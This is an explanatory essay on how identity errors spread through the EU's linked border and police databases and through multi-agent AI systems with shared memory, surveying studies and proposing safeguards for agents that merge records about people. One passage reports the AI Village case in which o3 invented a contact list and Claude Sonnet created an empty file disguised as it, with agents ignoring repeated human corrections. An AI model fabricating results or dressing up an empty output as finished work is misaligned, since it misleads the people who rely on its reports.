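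Vavoula goes further and argues that the repository amounts to unlawful mass surveillance. The Court of Justice accepted in 2017 that a planned transfer of air passenger data to Canada was not generalised surveillance, partly because it covered only people flying there. It had already rejected laws that made companies keep the phone and internet records of practically everyone in the EU. Vavoula compares the repository to those laws because it covers nearly every non-EU national who has dealt with an EU border or visa authority. But phone records reveal much more about daily life than a name, a passport number and a set of fingerprints, which weakens the comparison. No European court had tested the databases against fundamental rights when she wrote.

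Blasi Casagran accepts that linking will make border and police work more efficient, but she objects that the EU combined its legal powers over borders and over police cooperation, which lets it treat two different aims as one general purpose. She gives the example of a 13-year-old Syrian boy who reaches the Greek border alone. A search shows that the EU has already refused him asylum, and he must choose between a forced return to Turkey and living irregularly in Greece. The hit in this example is correct, but if the record belonged to another boy, the 13-year-old would have to prove the mistake without his parents.

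Limits on what data may be used for also affect who must answer for an error. If police may not use visa files, a force that relies on one has broken a rule, and the victim can point to that breach without knowing how the mistake arose. If every use is lawful, the victim has to prove that the data was wrong and find out who made it wrong, which is much harder.

eu-LISA's reply to such critics, as Biometric Update reported it, was that linking changes neither the purpose limits nor the access rights of each database. It added that authorities may use more than one biometric to reduce false matches. The point about access rights is largely correct on paper, and a second biometric could prevent some wrong links. Neither point helps someone whose link is already wrong. Biometric Update also asked whether there would be guidance for countries on transparency, and the agency didn't answer.

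### Joint supervision since 2023

Data protection authorities can follow an error across borders more easily than a traveller can. Each national authority is entitled to see its own country's logs, and the EDPS can see those of eu-LISA, Europol and the Frontex unit. Together they could reconstruct Samia's case from the visa counter to the red link, which none of them could do alone. The 2019 regulations require them to cooperate actively.

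They do this through the Coordinated Supervision Committee, which works within the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and has covered SIS since March 2023. By the end of 2024 the committee had updated the guide to people's access rights, run an information campaign and collected statistics on how people used those rights, according to the EDPB's *CSC Report of Activities 2022-2024* (2025). It had also worked on alerts for discreet checks, whose subjects are among the least likely to learn that they are in the system.

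The committee next took on VIS, which a separate group had supervised until the end of 2024 (Lexxion, *Data Protection Insider, Issue 136*). It first dealt with VIS in December of that year, according to EDPB's *17th meeting of the Coordinated Supervision Committee* (2025). EDPB's *Work Programme 2025-2026* (2025) added Eurodac and anticipated the EES, ETIAS and the linking framework. By June 2025 the EDPS had also published a form for reporting security incidents that covers the linking components, according to the minutes in EDPB (2025). The form wouldn't capture a wrong link caused by a clerk swapping two sets of prints, because that isn't a security incident.

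This work is mostly preparatory so far. Guides help people who already suspect an error, and the statistics on SIS varied too much between countries to support conclusions. According to EDPB (2025), the committee has promised support for joint audits and proper monitoring of data flows between systems. National authorities must also publish the number of correction requests each year and their outcomes, although, as with VIS, a low number does not necessarily mean few errors.

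The detector's delay gives the committee time for a more useful test. It could ask eu-LISA to add a fictitious traveller with swapped fingerprints to a test copy of the databases and let officials in one country mark the link red. Authorities in the other countries would then try to trace the error to the consulate and correct every record. The committee could time each step and note where the process failed, before the same failure affected a real traveller.

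## Experiments on error in AI pipelines and groups of agents

AI researchers routinely give one model a false fact, connect it to other models and read every message that follows. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment on the European databases by planting a false record in a test copy and following it from office to office.

Most of these experiments use large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching the web or writing to a database. In an AI pipeline, several models or tools run in sequence, each working on the output of the one before. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task and exchange messages or records.

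### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In a coordinated team, one agent handed out the work and checked the results. In a debating team, the agents discussed their answers. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some discussion.

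The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. They gave teams and single agents the same total text budget, so a team couldn't do better simply by using more computing power.

| Share of tasks completed | Single agent | Independent team | Coordinated team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
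| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Average of all six sets | 47% | 37% | 46% | 48% |

The result depended largely on whether agents could divide the task. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulation while another reads company filings, and a coordinator combines what they found. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the stones and finish the object in three turns. A team gave one agent the lookup and another an unnecessary inventory check. Linking a traveller's records is more like planning, because the asylum office has to work with whatever the consulate filed.

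The study measures error amplification in two ways. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a team that fails 60% of tasks where one agent fails 50% has an amplification of 1.2. Trace-level amplification estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause, based on the text they produce while working. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for coordinated ones.

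Task-level amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The averages in the table give 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for coordinated ones. Trace-level amplification on its own also didn't significantly predict team performance once the researchers had accounted for efficiency and other factors.

They also counted factual errors. Teams with a coordinator or a debate made about 23% fewer than a single agent, and independent teams made about 5% more. A coordinated team can therefore look four times worse than one agent or a fifth better, depending on the measure. On every measure, teams do worse when nobody compares the answers before combining them.

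Adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the tasks. The models in the study date from 2025, and today's models would probably pass that level on more of these tasks.

### What goes wrong inside a team

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems into 14 types. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents that repeated steps or lost the conversation history. About 32% came from misalignment between agents, for instance when a conversation restarted for no reason. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work.

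For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, human experts studied 150 complete logs of agents at work and reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the labels in the collection of more than 1,600 logs come from a language model that agreed closely with the experts on a sample. The paper's percentages are shares of the recorded failures, not the chance that a team of agents will fail.

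Missing checks can also make a pipeline too confident. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents estimating the probability of an event. In one case, a pipeline's later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the pipeline settled on a confident figure. In another, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared.

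Such failures are hard to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a test in which three agents planned a trip and one had the weather for the wrong month. When a teammate pointed out the mistake, the model that scored the messages counted that message as a new error. A study scored this way can report that an error spread when an agent had caught it.

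### How one false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and followed it round by round. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if it stated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it.

| Layout of the team | Chance that an agent passes the claim to a neighbour in one round | Share of agents holding the claim at the end |
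|---|---|---|
| All messages go through one central agent | 67% | 100% |
| Agents in successive layers | 92% | 92% |
| Layers with links between neighbours | 85% | 82% |
| Every agent talks to the others | 37% | 98% |

The middle column comes from a mathematical model the researchers fitted to the results. When every agent talks to the others, each message is less persuasive, but each agent hears the claim from several colleagues. If four colleagues hold the claim, the chance that an agent adopts it in the next round is 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84%.

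In the same model, agents that had accepted the false claim almost never abandoned it, with an estimated rate of between 0 and 2.5% a round.

More connections can also protect a team. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Teams of equals completed 53% of their tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%, because evidence could still reach the agents in a team of equals by another route. In 21% of the failures, there was no sign at the time that anything was wrong. The two experiments are consistent if the outcome depends on whether a true version still reaches the agents. Extra connections spread a false claim faster, but they also spread the correct information if an agent has it.

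### Honest agents with bad information

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which no agent tried to deceive the others but some had read a misleading passage. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while one about something else usually did little harm.

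The researchers then formed teams of three and gave the passage to one, two or all of the agents. They compared each debate with a simple vote among three copies of the same model that had read the same passages but couldn't talk to each other. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having more agents. If only one agent in three has bad information, the other two can outvote it without any discussion.

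With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote without debate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The misinformed agent disagreed with the other agents more often, so it had more chances to change their answers, but it was no more persuasive than any other dissenter.

When two or all three agents had read the false passage, two of the three models improved after a debate, by up to 24 points. This is surprising, because a team in which everyone has read the same false passage has no informed member to correct the others. Probably, the models had learned the right answer in training and the discussion gave them a chance to reconsider. An official who has never met Samia has no such knowledge.

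A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points in teams that voted, and it caused no significant loss in those teams when the passage was true.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

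Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking one model's answers with another company's model may therefore help less as models improve.

The researchers also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marking model scored weaker models too high, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also scored stronger models too low, since it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong itself.

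Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

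Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as model errors are debatable. The correlation might be lower on clearer questions. But at a correlation of 0.39, two checkers that each let through 2% of false links would both let through the same false link about 20 times as often as if their errors were independent.

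*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model that was.

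Shared errors can also lead every employer to reject the same person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But the result does show that rejections from 20 employers may be much weaker evidence against an applicant than they seem.

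### Deciding whether two records match

The experiment closest to the European project tests whether models can tell if two watchlist entries describe the same person, company or ship. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. The pairs come from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists and similar registers, and its analysts had already decided which ones matched.

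The researchers compared language models with the rule-based program that OpenSanctions had used. Their published figures give these error rates:

| Matcher | Share of different pairs it wrongly matched | Share of true pairs it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3% | 7.9% |

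The rule-based program looks very poor partly because OpenSanctions set it to catch nearly every possible match and leave the sorting to analysts. It gave a near-maximum score of 0.98 to a pair of men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who shared a name but had different identity numbers and fathers.

The language models did far better, but their error rates can't be used directly in a calculation like the one for fingerprints. An earlier step had already discarded pairs with nothing in common, so the models were tested mostly on lookalikes. In the test, 77% of the pairs were true matches, and only about 1% of GPT-4o's declared matches were wrong. If another project gave it a list in which only 10 of every 100 pairs were true matches, then at the same error rates it would find nearly all 10 but wrongly match about 3.5 of the other 90, so about 26% of its declared matches would be false.

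Language models usually missed a true match because a name was written in another alphabet or a detail was slightly wrong, such as a date one digit off. The EU's similarity rules allow for both. The models' instructions probably contributed, because they were to look for contradictions. They were also to assume a match unless they found a contradiction, and not to treat a missing field as evidence of a difference. That would be dangerous for the two men named Kim Min-jun. If the alert on one of them lists no passport or fingerprints, nothing in it contradicts the other man's application, and a model that followed the instructions would match the two men.

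When OpenSanctions merges two records of a person, its software automatically merges the records of that person's public offices as well. These automatic merges account for 254,000 of the pairs in the collection, compared with 328,000 matches that analysts made themselves. If an analyst merged two politicians by mistake, the software could then merge the records of their offices too.

### Wrong entries in a shared memory

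Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that they consult in later tasks, and some teams of agents share one. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a false entry gets into a shared store. Six agents read sources and proposed statements over six rounds, and a rule determined which statements entered the store. Another model then answered a question using only the store's contents. All the facts were invented, so no model could have learned them in training.

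When the store held one false statement on the subject and no true one, the answering model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. This range held for Claude Opus 5, a leading model released in 2026, and for three much smaller models. When the store also held a true statement, 15% of answers gave only the false version and 29% gave both. With three or more false statements and one true one, the share that gave only a false version rose to 42%.

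A police officer who searches the common identity repository is in much the same position as the answering model, because the screen shows one identity without showing where it came from. The asylum official handling Samia's case is better off because they have Samia's own visa file, which contradicts the link to Rim.

Li and colleagues also compared rules for admitting statements. One rule required two independent sources and tried to detect copies by comparing their wording. It admitted 12% to 31% of the false statements but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. Agents often supported a true statement with only one source, and a reworded copy of a false statement passed as a second source.

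When a rule admitted only statements from authoritative sources, answers were false in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that left enough statements in the store to answer from. But when the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a falsehood as an official register entry, 70% of the answers repeated it. Austria would have made the same mistake in Samia's case, when it took her fingerprints from Rim's visa file because the file was official.

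The researchers then gave one rule perfect knowledge of which statements were copies. The rule refused every copy, whether true or false, but still admitted 95% of false statements that came from a second, separate source. Knowing where a record came from can show that two entries aren't independent, but a false entry may have two independent sources.

One result suggests that shared memory doesn't always multiply errors. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared store, the agents proposed about a quarter as many statements, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Reading each other's notes had made the agents repeat themselves a great deal, though nearly all the false statements had come from the original sources. These runs admitted every statement, so they don't show whether the repetition would have caused a rule that counts supporters to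 accept false ones.

### How long a wrong entry lasts

*MemDoctor* (2026) followed planted errors through the memory of a single agent that handles text and images. When the researchers changed a stored value to a wrong one, the agent's failure rate rose by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. The increase in failures again depended on other evidence, and was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer but 10 points when another record or image did.

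Ordinary filters don't remove such entries. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a false graduation year is just as relevant, novel and recent as the true one, so filtering for those qualities gives no basis for rejecting it. The software that checks police alerts for bad data has the same weakness.

An agent can also copy an old error into a new record. In tests described in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), an agent used records of past tasks as examples, and a faulty example could cause errors in the current task. If the system stored the result, the errors could spread to later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that influences behaviour and one that the agent writes into a new summary. The difference matters for repair because deleting the original record leaves the summary in place. Refugees had the same problem when a misspelt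 name on an asylum decision was copied to their travel documents.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether a bias, such as a preference for long answers, passes from one agent to another through stored examples. The researchers detected this transfer when as few as 20% of the memories were biased, but some systems didn't pass the bias on.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured the effect of correcting an error. They built 144 conversations and replaced one answer in each with a version containing one false statement. The error could then reach later answers through the assistant's memory, or through the user's next question if the user took the statement as true. The error usually faded over time but lasted longer when it had entered the memory. Sometimes the assistant stopped mentioning the false statement but still repeated it when asked about it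 directly.

The researchers then tried three repairs. Correcting the course of the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The two separate figures add up to 97.7%, close to the combined figure, so each repair fixed a part of the error that the other did not. Samia needs corrections in both Italy and Austria for the same reason.

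Xiao and colleagues planted the error themselves, so they knew where it had gone. In a working system, someone would first have to find every copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, reports progress in limiting the spread of bad content between agents, but the methods it reviews don't yet provide a way to list everything an entry has affected, undo the results or notify users across several agents. They also don't let a user contest the entry that caused a decision.

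### How close the experiments come to identification

Planted errors show what happens after a mistake enters a system, but not how often a consular clerk will swap two sets of fingerprints or how many false links the EU's detector will make. The size of the effects also depends on the researchers' choices. Becker and colleagues, for instance, used only the most misleading passages in their team experiments.

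The figures on shared errors are also hard to apply to identification systems. Language models learn from similar text and tend to give the same wrong answer, so they are a poor guide to how often a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher would err together. They are a better guide to two programs that both compare names, or two officials who read the same misleading file.

In most of the experiments, one research group controls all the agents and can read all their messages, which no authority can do with the European databases. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different owners and keep private data, and compared their failures with the 14 types that Cemri and colleagues had found. Some failures occurred only because the agents had separate owners, while some of the 14 types couldn't occur, such as the loss of a conversation history that all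 the agents share. Experiments in which one group controls all the agents may therefore miss the failures that matter most when an error crosses a border.

The watchlist test is the best guide to how well a language model would match names and dates, because it uses real records and real identity questions. But Smith and colleagues tested one pair at a time and left out the step that combines matched pairs into groups, where chained merging happens.

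## Which lessons carry over to AI agents that share records

Some AI agents already merge records about people automatically. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes an agent memory that assigns each mention of a person or company to a single entry by comparing names, the other names that appear nearby and the dates of the mentions. The memory in *H-Mem* (2026) merges two entries of a compatible type when their names are similar enough, but keeps a link to the original text. The EU's rules require more than a similar name for an automatic link.

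The European databases are a useful guide to what can go wrong with such agents, but the comparison holds only in part.

| Feature | Linked databases | Agents that share records | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Different authorities, in different decades | Different teams or firms | Yes |
| New uses for old data | Visa fingerprints help to detect identity fraud | A chat with customer support feeds a credit decision | Yes |
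| Trust in the earlier answer | Austria copies prints from a visa file | An agent acts on another agent's message | Yes |
| Copies that outlive a correction | A misspelt name stays on travel documents | A conclusion stays in memory after someone corrects the fact behind it | Yes |
| Speed | Hours to settle a link, weeks to correct it | Seconds | No |
| Format | Mostly fixed fields | Often free text | No |
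| Rechecking a source | Slow, often across a border | Quick, if the source is still available | No |
| Checkers | Officials with different training | Often copies of one model | No |
| Legal duties | Detailed rules for each link | General data protection law and contracts | No |

The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat, files and a lasting memory, shows how a false record can persist after people correct it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file whose name made it look like the real list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people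 repeatedly told them that there was no list.

No agent there needed to work against the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure miscoordination, as opposed to conflict or collusion. The consulate, the police and the asylum office in Samia's case failed in the same way.

An agent writing free text can attach one person's debt to another person, an error that fixed database fields mostly prevent because each debt belongs to one record. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) found that agents choose one person or item and then make claims about it that their evidence doesn't support, sometimes while completing the task correctly. An agent's summary can therefore mix up two people even when their files are kept separate.

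The main advantage of agents is that they can easily recheck a source. A Dutch official who doubts an Italian visa file has to find the right office and wait, while an agent can reopen the original e-mail or send the customer a question. *Agentic ER* (Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues, 2026), a research plan, proposes matching software that would gather more evidence when a match is uncertain and consult a person if necessary.

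How far the comparison holds also depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The EU databases resemble the second kind, because each country controls only its own records. A company that runs all its own agents can order a correction everywhere, which neither eu-LISA nor the Commission can do.

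### Two customers in one file

Suppose a shop that sells washing machines on credit uses three agents. The intake agent reads applications, the matching agent finds the customer's existing file, and the decision agent approves or refuses. Owen Hughes, aged 31, applies by e-mail. His father, also called Owen Hughes, lives at the same address and missed three payments in 2024.

Without safeguards, the intake agent passes on one sentence with a name, an address and a request. The matching agent finds one customer with that name and address. Its instructions, like those in the watchlist test, don't treat a missing birth date as evidence of a difference, so it merges the son's details into the father's file. The decision agent sees the missed payments, refuses the request, and saves a note that Owen Hughes is a high-risk customer. It also sends the refusal to a credit broker, whose agent stores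 it.

The merge harms both men. The father's file now contains the son's e-mail address, so the next payment reminder goes to the son and reveals his father's debts. When the son complains, an employee sees the mistake and opens a new file for him. But the high-risk note and the broker's copy still carry his name, so his next application fails too.

With safeguards, the intake agent fills in a form and leaves the birth date blank. The matching agent keeps two files and records a possible link, with the name and address as evidence. The shop's software doesn't allow a refusal that depends on an unconfirmed link, so the decision agent asks the son for his date of birth. It differs from the father's, and the shop approves the sale.

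That check can fail too. If a shop assistant had copied the father's birth date from an old contract into the son's application, the dates would agree and the agent would confirm a false link. The other safeguards would then limit the damage. The refusal would list the missed payments and the file they came from, and an employee responsible for the link could undo the merge. The software would rework the decision and the note, and the broker would receive a correction.

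### Keeping a match unconfirmed

For agents, an unconfirmed match is the equivalent of a yellow link. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory built at Amazon that links similar names but never merges them. For each question, the agent collects every entry that might fit. If several remain, it asks the user which one they mean, and if none remain, it declines to answer.

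DISCERN was tested on invented sales conversations containing pairs of similarly named companies, such as Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million. On 15 questions that could refer to more than one company, it responded correctly to about 12, while the best of eight other systems responded correctly to six. It was weaker at keeping one company's facts out of answers about a similarly named one, scoring 82% compared with 90% for the best alternative.

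DISCERN takes about 7.6 seconds a question and is sometimes too cautious. It declined or asked for clarification on 91 of 100 questions that it couldn't answer from memory, and wrongly declined 3% of those it could. Another system declined 99 of the 100 but also 87% of the answerable ones, which would make it useless to the shop. A firm also needs employees to handle the cases that a question doesn't settle. If it receives 10,000 applications a month and 2% need five minutes of an employee's time, those cases take about 17 hours a month.

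An "unconfirmed" label helps only if the memory keeps it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied proposals that an assistant had made and the user had never accepted. In two personal agents, 86% to 100% of the proposals that stayed in memory were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. Agents that share records could store a possible match as a confirmed one in the same way.

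Chen and colleagues then added a list of who had proposed what and whether the user had agreed, and fixed rules that the software applied before any important action. The software also checked the original conversation for anything the list had missed. With one memory system, the share of unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model. But the agents passed only 36% and 51% of the paired tests, respectively, which required them to act when the user had agreed and ask when the user hadn't.

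The fixed rules matter because models don't reliably follow labels. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents could see other users' preferences, each labelled with its owner, and were told to treat them only as weak hints. Some still acted on another person's preferences. The shop should therefore block the refusal in its software and not depend on the decision agent to follow the label "unconfirmed".

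### Recording where each claim came from

Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who changed it, lets an employee trace a refusal back to the merge that caused it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tracing on a live memory service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which the vendor's staff co-wrote. All 50 test chains, each four steps long, led back to the right writers in less than a second per step. Tracing identifies who wrote an entry, but the entry can still be false.

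Agents also need provenance to find conclusions that depend on a corrected fact. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected false facts in an agent's memory but left the conclusions drawn from them. Answers to later questions were right 90.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% when the researchers also removed the outdated conclusions.

Recording every dependency would take a lot of resources, so a language model was asked to note only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. With five levels of reasoning, the model recorded about half of the true dependencies, but the software could still reach 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. With the same number of dependencies chosen at random, it reached only about two-thirds.

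Some facts don't affect the outcome of a decision. Suppose a shop refuses anyone who has missed payments or has no income, and an applicant seems to have both problems. If the missed payments turn out to belong to someone else, the lack of income still justifies the refusal. A record that mentions only the lack of income is enough for now, as long as the software checks both facts again whenever it reconsiders the decision.

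These tests used invented facts and yes-or-no rules. In a second test, where each answer depended on a chain of lookups, nearly every step mattered and the saving mostly disappeared. The shop's case is closer to the second test, because the refusal depends on the missed payments, which depend on the merge. If the matching agent doesn't record the merge as a step, the refusal won't be found when the merge is corrected.

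The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists information that would have helped Samia and that each message between agents should carry, including its sender, its receiver, the evidence it cites and whether anyone has verified it.

### Undoing a merge

A merge is easiest to undo if the software never overwrites anything. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for separately owned agents to combine what they know. When one statement replaces another, the software keeps both and adds a note that the first is out of date. If the merge was wrong, a further note reverses it. The system can't detect a wrong merge that looks right, and in a test it wrongly merged 1.3% of the candidate pairs, though these were pairs of statements, not people.

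Restoring the old record doesn't undo what the agents did with the merged one. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In 34 of them, the main fault was a record associated with the wrong user. The researchers identified the faulty memories for each method, then checked whether the method fixed the answer and whether the error came back when they asked the last question again.

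| Method | Cases fixed | Fixed cases that failed again | Cases still right on the second try | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo only the steps that affect the answer | 85% | 27% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a language model judge what to redo | 77% | 12% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Redo almost everything | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4.0 |

The fourth column multiplies the share of cases fixed by the share of those that stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues' method, in the first row, fixed the most cases at first but did worse on the second try than two slower methods. When a refusal could affect a customer for years, redoing almost everything seems worth four times the model calls, though about one case in five was wrong at the end.

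None of these repairs can take back an e-mail or a refusal that another firm has already seen. They also require somebody to diagnose the fault first, which is often the hardest part. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any kind of rollback.

Keeping old versions also conflicts with a customer's right to have data deleted. A time limit on old versions would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody could then undo an error that was discovered after the limit.

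### Sending the correction to everyone who used the record

A firm can correct its own memory and still leave the broker with the false refusal. In *MELD*, an agent publishes each status change to the others. Because some messages never arrive, pairs of agents also compare short summaries of the changes they hold and fetch any that are missing. The researchers cut the network connection between agents and restored it 30 times. After reconnecting, the agents agreed on the status of every claim all 30 times, compared with 11 times when the latest message replaced earlier ones.

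Agreement means only that all the agents hold the same version. The design also assumes that no participant deliberately publishes false claims, which would be a risky assumption on the open internet.

A correction can also arrive and have no effect. Margalit and colleagues found that the live service removed near-duplicates before checking for contradictions, so it could reject a correction as a repeat of the error. For example, "Owen Hughes missed three payments" and "Owen Hughes missed no payments" differ by only one word.

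Customers can't easily check what an agent has stored about them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that agents still revealed some information after users had deleted it. The memories that users could see, or obtain by asking general questions, left out 20% of the stored information on average. If the high-risk note is in the hidden part, the son won't know to ask for its removal.

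### Checks that don't repeat the same mistake

The shop could have a second model review each merge, but models often make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that nothing flags a shared error, because the two models agree. Using models from different companies may help a little, but the AI Village already had a mix of companies' models when its agents searched for the invented list.

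Comparing a match with related records gives the software some extra evidence. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) reports that, in a test on a film database, this removed about 12% of a language model's early false matches and left the rest.

The database cases suggest that using different evidence for a check matters more than using a different model. A DNA test freed Raof D., and driving-licence records cleared some of the voters in Texas. In the shop, an account number from a recent bill or a call to the father would be better evidence than a second reading of the same e-mail. I found no controlled test that compares a second model with new evidence on merged personal records. It would be easy to run, and it is the test I would most like to see.

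### A named owner for each link

In the EU system, the authority that settles a link is responsible for it. A shop could do the same by naming an employee who can approve or undo the links that its matching agent makes. The shop would need to keep the employee's name with each link and give the employee enough time and power to act.

When another firm's agent made the link, investigators first have to find the firm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that people who see an agent cause harm often can't trace it to its operator. It proposes placing a distinctive marker in the agent's path, so that the model's vendor can search its logs for the marker and find the account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests attaching each agent's actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a company. This could help investigators even when that person or company isn't fully responsible for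 what the agent did.

Signatures help only if each agent has its own signing key. In the version of *MELD* that the researchers tested, all agents sign messages with one shared key, which proves that a message came from the group but not which member sent it. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the log of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to its account of events, though it doesn't prove the account is true.

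In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such identity schemes would work at scale. These schemes are still less developed than the EU's logs.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Tests on AI agents | What the database record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed state | Delay and extra questions | Yes, in simulated conversations | Missouri suspended voters first and then restored hundreds |
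| Provenance | Storage and extra model calls | Yes, on invented facts and one live service | Officers can't see the source of a record in the repository |
| Reversible merges | Keeping old data and redoing work | Yes, in simulated tasks, with frequent relapses | No links to undo yet, because the detector isn't running |
| Corrections to every user | A list of recipients | In part, for agents on one network | Misspelt names survived on travel documents |
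| Independent evidence | Customers' and employees' time | Very little | Passports, licences and DNA exposed false matches |
| Named owner | Staff time | None on links between people's records | Victims had to search for the right office |

### What the law requires

The GDPR applies to personal data that an agent handles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that the organisation that controls the data is responsible for what its agent does with it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same view, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). So the son doesn't have to find out which of the shop's three agents made the mistake.

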